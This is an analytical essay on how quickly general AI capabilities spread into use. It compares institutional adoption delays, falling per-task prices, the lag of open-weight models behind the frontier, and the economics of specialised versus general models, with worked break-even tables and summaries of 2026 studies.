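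Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many of the limits are outside the AI system, so a better system does not remove them. A hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to share patient records. A doctor who acts on bad advice from an AI can still be sued for malpractice. Customers may want years of good results before they trust a system with anything important. Many jobs also need physical equipment that somebody has to build.

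How well this answers the self-integration argument depends on why each obstacle takes time. Some institutional delays come from labour shortages. A general system could clear a regulator's backlog of product reviews, for example, if the regulator were willing to use it. Other delays come from waiting for something to happen, as in Narayanan's example of clinical trials, which often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. A researcher with unlimited labour still needs five years to find out how many patients survive for five years. Delays can also come from disputes, such as those over who should pay for an AI's mistakes, and drafting contracts faster does not make the parties agree.

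Suppose a firm needs 24 months to introduce a system: 12 for engineering, six waiting for reviewers and six for supervised trials. If AI does the engineering almost instantly, the project still takes 12 months. If AI also does the reviewers' work almost instantly, it takes six, a quarter of the original time. With the same fourfold speedup, a transition that once took 40 years would take ten. Both sides could claim some support from this result, since ten years is very fast by historical standards but slow compared with recent progress in AI.

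Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as evidence that companies gain little by rushing. Waymo, which reportedly expanded cautiously, leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused much of the difference in success. But these are only a few companies, and the lesson may not apply to work where mistakes have minor consequences, such as a refund.

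Institutions could also decide to move faster. A government afraid of falling behind a rival might relax its rules, and a firm losing customers might take more risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", because it assumes that people will keep AI under human supervision. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. In a May 2026 post on their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they exempt deliberate misuse from the argument about slow diffusion, because attackers can do harm without getting an organisation to adopt AI.

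### Whether specialised systems win approval sooner

Specialised systems might get past some of these obstacles more easily. Narayanan argues that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running automatically. By this argument, a specialised system can run automatically where the stakes are high because it isn't general-purpose.

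The reason is reliability. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose greatly, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. One part of reliability is consistency. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. A firm could use the consistent agent by giving it only the tasks it always gets right. The result would be a specialised product, even if it ran on a general model. Somebody would have to check all of the inconsistent agent's work.

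A system that does one narrow job is also easier to test. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. A system that reads one kind of X-ray needs one such test, but a system that does 100 unrelated tasks needs 100 of them, or 300,000 trials. A hospital could avoid most of this testing by approving a general system for X-rays alone. But it might have to check that the system still read X-rays correctly after every update, even if the update was meant to improve its coding.

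A narrow system can still fail badly. Epic, which sells software for hospital records, made a tool that only predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Even three thousand successful trials would be little evidence that a tool works if they all had this flaw.

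Institutions also seem to prefer simple systems. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, including predictions of crime, insurance claims and child maltreatment. Most use decades-old statistical methods with relatively few inputs. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation. This is better evidence that institutions prefer simple systems than that they prefer specialised ones, since a neural network with one job can be as hard to understand as one with many.

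Specialised programs were making high-stakes financial trades automatically long before capable language models existed. They are thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. Regulators then introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. A rule this simple can work because trading programs all act through prices. Regulators would struggle to find an equivalent for a general assistant that books travel, writes contracts and gives medical advice.

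An insurer might also prefer a specialised system, because thousands of similar decisions make it easier to estimate how often the system fails and what a failure costs. But a flaw in a shared base model could lead to claims on many such systems at once. None of these cases compares a specialised system with a general one in the same job, so it is unclear how much sooner the specialised one would be approved.

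### A separate integration for each system

A firm that wants to automate many tasks with specialised AI has to connect many systems, even if each one is approved quickly. Suppose a hospital has one team that introduces AI to one task at a time. A general system takes 12 months to connect and approve, plus one month for each task. A specialised system takes four months, but the hospital needs a separate one for each task. The table shows how many months the team would need.

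| Tasks | General system | Specialised systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 22 | 40 |
| 20 | 32 | 80 |

These numbers are made up, but they show how specialisation could make automation start sooner and finish later. The hospital could also use specialised systems for its most urgent tasks while it prepares the general one. Suppliers could install several specialised systems at once, but the hospital's staff would still have to approve each one and learn to use it.

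A general system could also do the engineering for the specialised ones. If engineering takes three of the four months and approval takes one, the hospital could then introduce 20 specialised systems in 20 months. If engineering takes one month and approval takes three, it would still need 60 months.

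## How long a frontier capability stays expensive and exclusive

A hospital won't start approving an AI system until it can afford the system. While only one company has the system, that company decides who can buy it. Researchers have measured how quickly a given language model capability gets cheaper and how long other developers take to match it.

### The price of a fixed test score

Providers charge for language models by the token, and newer models often use many more tokens. If a new model costs a fifth as much per token as an older one but uses four times as many tokens, it costs 80% as much to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the cost of running a whole benchmark. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025.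 It then estimates how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell. The main results leave out any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one, since customers rarely have a reason to choose it.

The table shows how many times cheaper the same score became each year.

| Test | All models | 90% confidence range | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without the effect of cheaper chips |
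|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI had estimated a fall of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower because they count the extra tokens, cover a later period and include many more models.

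The software result is the closest of the three to paid work and also the least certain. It comes from only 13 data points. A figure below 1 would mean that prices rose.

The open-weight column helps separate the causes of falling prices. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. Chips of a given performance get about 30% cheaper each year, and after allowing for that, open-weight prices still fall about threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this remaining fall to better algorithms, in which they include better training data and distillation. They suggest that prices fall faster across all models partly because competition is growing. If the seller of the first general system has no close competitor, its costs could fall fivefold in a year while its price stays the same.

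Prices also fell much faster for the best scores than for the worst. On the science questions, the price of a score in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest range. Cheaper chips alone would explain most of the slower decline. A capability might therefore get cheaper very quickly at first and more slowly later.

### A $1,000 task after three years

Suppose a task costs $1,000 with the first general system and $50 with a human worker. If the system's price falls by a factor of *f* each year, it will be 1,000/*f*ᵗ dollars after *t* years. The table includes a threefold yearly fall, which is roughly what better algorithms would achieve without cheaper chips or more competition.

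| Fall per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $333 | $111 | $37 | 33 months |
| 5 times | $200 | $40 | $8 | 22 months |
| 10 times | $100 | $10 | $1 | 16 months |

At the measured rates, a cost of $1,000 would fall to $1 in three to just over four years, compared with six years in Newman's 2023 example.

The price data cover less than three years, however, and prices could start to fall more slowly. If they fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year, the task would still cost about $204 after three years. A shortage of computing power could also keep prices up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

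Prices for real work in 2026 still fell at least as fast as the trend of fivefold to tenfold a year, which would roughly halve them in four months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared what pairs of models cost on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12, a slightly faster fall than the trend. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a much faster fall than the trend. But tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones, and the comparison uses advertised prices, which may differ from the cost of running the models.

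### Whether high running costs persist

The newest capabilities get more expensive even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running whichever model scored best rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running one version of its o3 model on a test of abstract puzzles.

Developers now improve their models through reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this training helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer reasoning, so someone has to pay for that reasoning every time the model does a task.

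Ord supports this with a chart that OpenAI published for its o1 model. Giving the model 100 times as much computation to answer competition mathematics questions raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. To get the same improvement from reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have to use 100 times 100, or 10,000, times as much.

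Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the 10,000 depends on slopes read from a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis, and that better training methods can make the slope much steeper. Its main objection is that running costs for a given capability don't stay high. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, but the total cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. In Epoch AI's example, a $50,000 programming job would cost $500 two years later if prices fell tenfold a year.

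Epoch AI cautions in its reply that models below some size may never be good at broad, independent work, however well developers train them. Small models distilled from large ones also seem to fail more easily in unfamiliar situations. They do unusually well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may exaggerate how quickly useful work gets cheaper.

Ord had raised a related worry in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord divides the cost of reaching a time horizon by its length to get an hourly rate comparable with wages. At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer, but they cost much more near the limit of their abilities.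 GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially.

Ord is cautious about the evidence, which covers only a few models. METR estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the prices of an older one, and he suspects the true costs are several times lower.

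The calculation can also overstate the cost, because it uses the spending limit per task instead of the typical cost of a task. Suppose a model's longest successes are on four-hour tasks that cost $40 each, so it needs a $40 limit. If its time horizon is two hours, the method gives $20 an hour, even though the four-hour tasks cost only $10 an hour. The absolute figures are therefore weak evidence that AI agents cost as much as people.

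Ord and Epoch AI both expect that users could wait for prices to come down, but they disagree about whether the wait gets longer with each new generation. If each year's best model costs three times as much to run at launch as the last one did, and prices then fall fivefold a year, the wait for any given price grows by about eight months with each year of progress. If launch costs rise 18-fold a year, the wait grows by about 22 months. In either case, affordable AI would fall further behind the best AI, as Ord predicts, even though every capability would get cheaper as quickly as Epoch AI says. This assumes that customers won't pay more for the newer model. If it can do jobs worth three times as much, a threefold rise in cost adds nothing to the wait.

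Progress also depends more on extra spending in some subjects than in others. Gundlach and colleagues find that when they held the cost of running the test constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast, while most of the improvement in mathematics and software remained.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The leader's prices matter less once customers can get the same capability elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points.

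*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and measures the lag on a single day, 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A customer unwilling to use a Chinese model would therefore have been about three months further behind the frontier.

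Part of the difference between three months and four could come from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. If the next leading open-weight model came 120 days later and was also 64 days behind on release, the lag between the two releases would range from 64 to 184 days and average 124, or about four months.

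The choice of test can matter more. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a trend line to the lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on that date. But across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout, and Dborin did not mean the title entirely seriously. On 3 December, Raschka's measure still showed a lag of 93 days.

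In 2026, government testers found that open-weight models lagged the US frontier by four to eight months. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. On cybersecurity, it matched a model only four months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 in April. DeepSeek V4 wasn't the best open-weight model on every test, and a weaker model will look further behind.

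The lag also varies with the kind of work. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, although AISI can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the simulation results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

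By October 2026 the lag on cybersecurity looked longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Two closed models had made unusually large gains in April, and AISI had warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. A model can also be near the frontier in general but not in cybersecurity. Kimi K3 came third on a leading general index in summer 2026, according to the newsletter Interconnects, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight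 models*.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between leading models and open-weight models opens and closes in cycles. A leading company moves ahead with a new kind of model, and then other developers work out how it did so. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the next cycle, when models became reliable agents, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match one leading model and six months to match another. The paper concludes that the time to catch up halves in each cycle, but there have been only three cycles, and the fall from 8.5 months to six is only about 30%.

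If the first general system comes from a new method, followers might need longer than the average lag to match it, because averages include the quiet periods between breakthroughs.

### Models that run on one graphics card

Most leading open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so the lag behind the frontier is longer for models that run on cheap hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the Korean company LG released a model in July 2025 that scored 74% on the graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% just over seven months earlier.

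If the card lasts three years, it costs less than $2.50 a day before electricity. Epoch AI points out that at that price, a company would struggle to keep a market advantage by selling a fixed level of capability, and would have to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration. However, one card can't serve many people at once, and small open-weight models are more likely than large ones to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The estimate is more than a year old, and Epoch AI had not listed a newer one by the end of October 2026.

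Having the weights does not make every task cheap either. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that open weights would matter somewhat less if the best results came to depend on heavy computation at each use. Anyone could still download such a model, but only well-funded users could afford its best results.

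### What the measured lags leave out

A model can match the leading model's benchmark scores and still be less useful. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. One reason they give is that Anthropic's products are better. Another is that developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark.

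These studies also measure the lag from the leader's release of a model, which can be long after the capability first exists. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for a more recent Anthropic model. If a company holds a model back for 114 days and an open-weight model matches it 64 days after release, the capability has been exclusive for 178 days, almost three times the measured lag. Followers have private models too, so the gap between laboratories could be smaller than this.

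Reliability is harder to compare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind the best closed models in the length of task they can do. When the best closed models can do 12-hour tasks, open-weight ones would manage tasks of about seven hours. But both task lengths are for a 50% success rate, and the lag could be very different for a firm that needs 99%.

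The most important omission is that followers learn from the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leader's computing power stay so close behind. They can copy methods because researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Followers can also distil the leader's models, which Epoch AI thinks could cut the computing power they need several-fold. But even a follower that understood a new model immediately might need three months to train its own.

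We therefore see a four-month lag when the leader sells access to its best models. If the leader kept the first general system to itself, followers could still hire its staff, but they would have no outputs to train on and no product to study. Nobody knows how much longer they would take to catch up. Interconnects attributes at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's success to training on American models' outputs, which suggests that the lag would not grow much. Epoch AI's estimate suggests a larger effect.

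The same lag in time could also mean a much larger gap in ability, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. A four-month lag now equals about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If a general system made the leader's research ten times as fast and followers stayed four months behind, the gap would be about 80 points. We can infer little about such a period from today's lags, because Epoch AI thinks the leading companies' own models have so far sped up their research only modestly.

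### From general models to specialised ones

All these lags are for general models, which developers adapt to build many specialised systems. A developer who needs the weights of a frontier-level model would wait about four months for an open-weight one. If adapting it took another two months, the specialised system would arrive six months after the capability. The company that built the leading general model could start adapting it at once, as could any customer it allowed to do so. The first specialised systems might therefore come from that company.

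For some narrow tasks, outsiders could distil the general system's ability into a small existing model without waiting for an open-weight model that matches the leader at everything. Epoch AI expects much larger reductions in the computing required when a developer needs only a narrow capability. Its figures show how much of DeepSeek-R1's performance distilled models of different sizes retain.

| Model | Parameters used per token | School and competition mathematics (MATH) | Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science |
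|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, very small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The very small model keeps most of the original's ability on the easier mathematics test but loses more than half its score on the harder one. It keeps very little on the science questions, where guessing would score 25%. So a small model is adequate only if the subject is narrow and the task is fairly easy for the general model. This suggests that cheap specialised systems would follow quickly for routine work and slowly for work that only the newest general system can do.

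The lag for a particular task could also be longer than the general lag, as it was for hacking and furniture. A developer may need private data that the general system's outputs can't replace, or may need months to build a way to check results. None of these studies measures how soon a specialised system matches the frontier on its own task.

Falling prices make a specialised system cheaper to build, but they also make the general models it competes with cheaper. Suppose a specialised system costs a fifth as much to run as today's general model, and the price of that model's capability falls fivefold a year. The specialised system's cost advantage will be gone in a year. If the system takes six months to build, customers will benefit from the lower price for only six months, unless the developer makes the system cheaper too.

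## When a specialised system is worth building

A specialised system is worth building only if it recovers its development cost before general models become as cheap to run. Makers of specialised computer chips faced the same problem for decades, and for most of that time buyers chose general-purpose chips.

### The precedent of computer chips

A universal processor, such as a laptop's main chip, can run any program, while a specialised processor runs fewer kinds of program but does so faster and on less power. In 2018, bringing a specialised chip to market cost about $80 million with the latest manufacturing technology, or about $30 million with an older one. A universal processor has similar fixed costs, but its maker can usually spread them over many more sales.

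Buyers who did not want to pay extra for a specialised chip could wait for universal processors to catch up. When universal processors were improving fastest, their performance rose by about 48% a year, so they matched a specialised chip twice as fast in about 21 months. From 2008 to 2013 their performance rose by only about 8% a year, and at that rate catching up would have taken nine years. The table gives one estimate of how many specialised chips a maker had to produce for the investment to pay off.

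| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Universal chips improve 48% a year | Universal chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Specialised chips are worth building when the volume is large, they are much faster than general chips, and general chips are improving slowly. They are best suited to regular, predictable calculations that can be done in parallel.

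While universal chips were improving quickly, their sales also paid for research, which made them better and attracted more buyers. But if the users with the most to gain move to specialised chips, universal chips earn less and improve more slowly, which gives other users a reason to leave. A general AI system could have the same problem if specialised competitors took over the tasks it is used for most.

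A specialised product can also become more general. Graphics processors (GPUs) were designed to draw images, but AI researchers rewrote their algorithms to run on them. GPUs are now the general option that makers of narrower AI chips have to beat. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes one such narrower chip, which fixes the structure of a small language model in its circuits but lets the owner load different parameters. A new task then needs a new training run instead of a new chip.

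By one calculation, a leading Nvidia GPU running a small model uses more than 99.7% of its energy on something other than arithmetic, such as fetching parameters from memory. With 12 users, a proposed specialised chip is expected to produce text 110 times as fast as the GPU, with 1/690 of the energy. These are estimates for a chip that nobody has made yet, and better software on the GPU might halve both advantages. The chip would also lose much of its value if developers moved to models with a different structure.

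### A break-even calculation

The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose, for illustration, that a general system costs 10 cents a query and a specialised one costs 1 cent, for a task with 10 million queries a year. If neither cost changed, the specialised system would save $900,000 a year.

But the general system's price will probably fall. If it falls fivefold a year, at the low end of the recent estimates, it reaches 1 cent after 1.4 years. By then the specialised system has saved about $416,000 in total, which is the most that anyone should spend on developing it. The general formula for the total saving is

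*N* × [*g* − *s* − *s* ln(*g*/*s*)] / ln *f*,

where *N* is the number of queries a year, *g* is the general system's starting cost per query, *s* is the specialised system's cost and *f* is how many times cheaper the general system becomes each year. The last column of the table assumes that the specialised system takes six months to build, while the general system's price keeps falling.

| Yearly fall in the general system's price | Saving ends after | Total saving if ready immediately | Total saving if ready in six months |
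|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | $966,000 | $594,000 |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | $416,000 | $123,000 |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | $291,000 | $44,000 |

Fast progress at the frontier therefore discourages specialising, and much more so when the specialised system takes time to develop. If costs fall fivefold each year, six months of development removes about 70% of the saving.

The same progress could make the specialised system cheaper to run. If its cost also fell fivefold a year, it would stay ten times cheaper than the general system indefinitely. The total saving would rise only from $416,000 to about $559,000, because the general system would soon be so cheap that saving 90% of its price would be worth little. Growing use would matter more. If the number of queries also tripled each year, the total saving would eventually reach about $1.76 million.

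A software developer can adjust to progress more easily than a chipmaker. If a better small model comes out, the developer can fine-tune it on the same data and reuse the same tests, so part of the original investment outlasts the first specialised system.

### Cheap models for repetitive work

The calculation assumes that both systems do the job equally well. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how close cheap models can come to equal performance on seven kinds of routine work, including approving budgets, auditing attendance records and reorganising computer code. They changed only the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and checks its work.

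Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong general model, redesigned the harness by studying a small model's failed attempts, making edits and testing whether the results improved. For the budget task, it gave the small model a step-by-step plan, removed unnecessary tools and added a check that stopped the small model from sending the same message twice. Yang and colleagues then tested the best harness on examples not used in the search. The table compares Gemini with Gemma 4 26B, the best of three small models.

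| Task | Gemini: success | Gemma: success before | Gemma: success after | Gemini: cost per task | Gemma: cost per task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving budgets | 97.3% | 75.0% | 98.3% | $0.219 | $0.017 |
| Finding anomalies in sensor data | 98.9% | 5.0% | 99.4% | $1.450 | $0.033 |
| Reorganising code | 86.1% | 32.2% | 65.0% | $1.116 | $0.147 |
| Managing a shopping website | 76.7% | 1.1% | 45.6% | $2.011 | $0.165 |
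| Average of all seven | 89.7% | 31.4% | 80.2% | $1.735 | $0.071 |

The small model did best when every example followed much the same procedure. When Yang and colleagues mixed more procedures into the budget and attendance tasks, average success with the new harnesses fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. The small model also needed some ability of its own, as the weakest of the three small models averaged only 25.0% even with a redesigned harness.

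Each search for a better harness cost $20, which the researchers say a firm would recover after 13 tasks on average. But they ran three searches for each combination of task and model and kept the best result, so $60 is a fairer figure. With Gemma, a firm would still recover that after only about 36 tasks. A firm that later changed its small model would have to search again, because different models needed different fixes.

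These figures leave out the cost of failures. Gemma fails about 9.5 percentage points more often than Gemini but saves $1.66 per task. If a person has to redo each failed task, Gemini becomes the cheaper choice once a failure costs more than about $17.50. For the shopping website, the threshold is about $6. For budgets, Gemma is both cheaper and slightly more accurate, so it remains the cheaper choice whatever a failure costs.

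Gemini used the ordinary harness throughout, so a redesigned one might have improved its results too. The tasks also had clear right answers, which were necessary for comparing harnesses during the search.

### When a newer general model is better

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, went further and retrained a model. In *Salesforce Koa*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) started with an open-weight Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning on simulated business conversations. A second AI model played the customer, imitated the software tools and judged whether Koa had resolved the request.

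The table compares Koa with the model it started from and two general models from OpenAI. The first test consists of 97 jobs to be done from start to finish, such as handling a customer's request. The others measure how often a model chooses the right software tool and gives it the right information, first on examples that people labelled and then on artificial ones.

| Model | Complete jobs | Tool use, labelled by people | Tool use, artificial examples |
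|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia base model | 79% | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| Koa | 87% | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 78.8% | 90.2% |

Koa beat GPT-4.1, a general model from April 2025, on complete jobs but lost to GPT-5.5, which came out a year later. Gemini 3.7 Flash also scored 91%. The differences are small, since four percentage points is only about four jobs. Koa did best on the examples that people labelled, but training on Salesforce's own kind of work raised the score there only from 82.5% to 84.2% and made no difference on the artificial examples.

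Koa's training also helped it little on other tasks. On a public test of customer service for telecom companies, it scored 59.2%, slightly below its base model, while GPT-5.5 scored 95.8%. If a newer general model is at least as accurate on the whole job, a firm would need another reason to choose Koa. Chen and colleagues mention cost and control over how the model runs.

General models have also beaten specialised ones in finance, where GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT, and in medicine. Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* on a small medical model from their company, John Snow Labs. It averaged 88.2% on standard tests of medical knowledge but correctly diagnosed only 24.0% of 915 difficult cases. Two general models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly diagnosed about 50% and 51%.

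The company then put its model in a five-stage workflow that extracts the facts of the case, looks up medical literature, lists possible diagnoses, compares the evidence for each and chooses one. This raised accuracy to 60.1%, above both general models. But the general models were tested without the workflow, and Bayeshi and colleagues found that it can correct some of those models' failures too. The result is therefore better evidence for a specialised workflow than for a specialised model.

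The saving in running costs is also too small to matter much here. The specialised system costs 0.72 cents per case, compared with 1.10 and 1.28 cents for the general models. A hospital group with 100,000 difficult cases a year would save between $380 and $560. A single wrong diagnosis could cost far more than that, so the specialised system would be worth building only if it improved the diagnoses.

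A specialised system can also lose to a new general model that is cheaper than earlier ones but not better. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, at a fifth of the price per token. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares the two on 23 tests, using mainly OpenAI's own results. Luna won only nine, but these included seven of the ten tests of professional and agentic work. It was much worse at finding information in long documents, scoring 41.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.5%.

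If Luna did a task equally well with the same number of tokens, the general system's price in the break-even example would fall from 10 cents to 2 cents in under three months. The specialised system would then save $100,000 a year instead of $900,000.

### Narrow roles and narrow tools

Developers can also give several copies of one general model different roles. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) let such copies compete as agents in a small market. At each step, the agents whose instructions match the situation bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and any reward from the task goes to the agent whose action earned it. An agent that helps a later one reach a good answer can therefore earn money without giving the answer itself. The system removes bankrupt agents and creates variations of rich ones.

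In a test on financial research, each specialist agent could use only one of four tools. Qi and colleagues added a generalist that could use all four, to see whether it would take over. The system made a few more versions of the generalist around the 11th and 12th tasks, but soon only one generalist remained. The number of specialists grew to about five to eight each for company filings and web search. Qi and colleagues think the specialists did better because their instructions became more precise, while the generalist's covered too many different things.

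All these agents ran on the same model, so the generalist was no more capable than the specialists. The experiment shows that narrow instructions can beat broad ones, but not whether small, cheap models could outcompete a large one. The market also ran for only about 30 tasks.

Narrow tools did much worse in a larger study at the software company ServiceNow. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms. Some agents used ready-made tools for particular operations, such as creating a record. Others had only a command line, where they could write their own code to control the platform. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents with ready-made tools completed 32.9% of tasks at an average cost of 51 cents, while those with a command line completed 72.7% at 56 cents. Results were similar with three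 other leading models.

Many tasks needed an action that no ready-made tool covered. Agents using the tools completed 11.5% to 18.5% of tasks on the platform with 83 tools. They completed about 56% to 69% on the platform with seven tools, because those seven could create, read, change or delete any kind of record. Bechard and colleagues used publicly available tools without extending them, so a firm that built tools for its own tasks would probably do better.

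Removing tools helped Yang and colleagues' small models because each job was predictable and the models often chose the wrong tool. Strong models make fewer such mistakes and lose more when tools are removed. In Qi and colleagues' market, the system could produce a new specialist when the existing ones failed, whereas a fixed set of tools stays incomplete until somebody adds to it.

### Sending each request to the right model

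A firm can use a specialised system for part of a job and a general system for the rest. Choosing a model for each request is called routing. In a cascade, which is one form of routing, every request goes to a cheap model first, and only requests with doubtful answers go on to an expensive one. At the prices in the break-even example, the cheap model costs 1 cent per request and the expensive one adds 10 cents. If 20% of requests go on to the expensive model, the average cost is 3 cents per request.

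The difficulty is knowing which answers to doubt. Kaliaperumal had a very small model answer 100 school mathematics problems four times each and took the most common answer to each, which was right for 62 of them. A simple statistical formula then ranked the answers by how likely they were to be correct, based on signs such as how well the four attempts agreed. Of the top 50 answers, 47 were right. If a perfect but expensive model had answered the other 50 problems, the two together would have got 97 right. Kaliaperumal designed the formula after seeing the results, so it might do worse on new problems.

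Routing saves little if the cheap model is rarely good enough. Kaliaperumal also compared six leading models on 14 difficult tests. The best single model averaged 97.6% of the highest score on each test, and choosing the better of two models for each test achieved 100%. Choosing the cheapest model that scored within one point of the best reduced costs by only about 5%, because the best model usually won by a wide margin.

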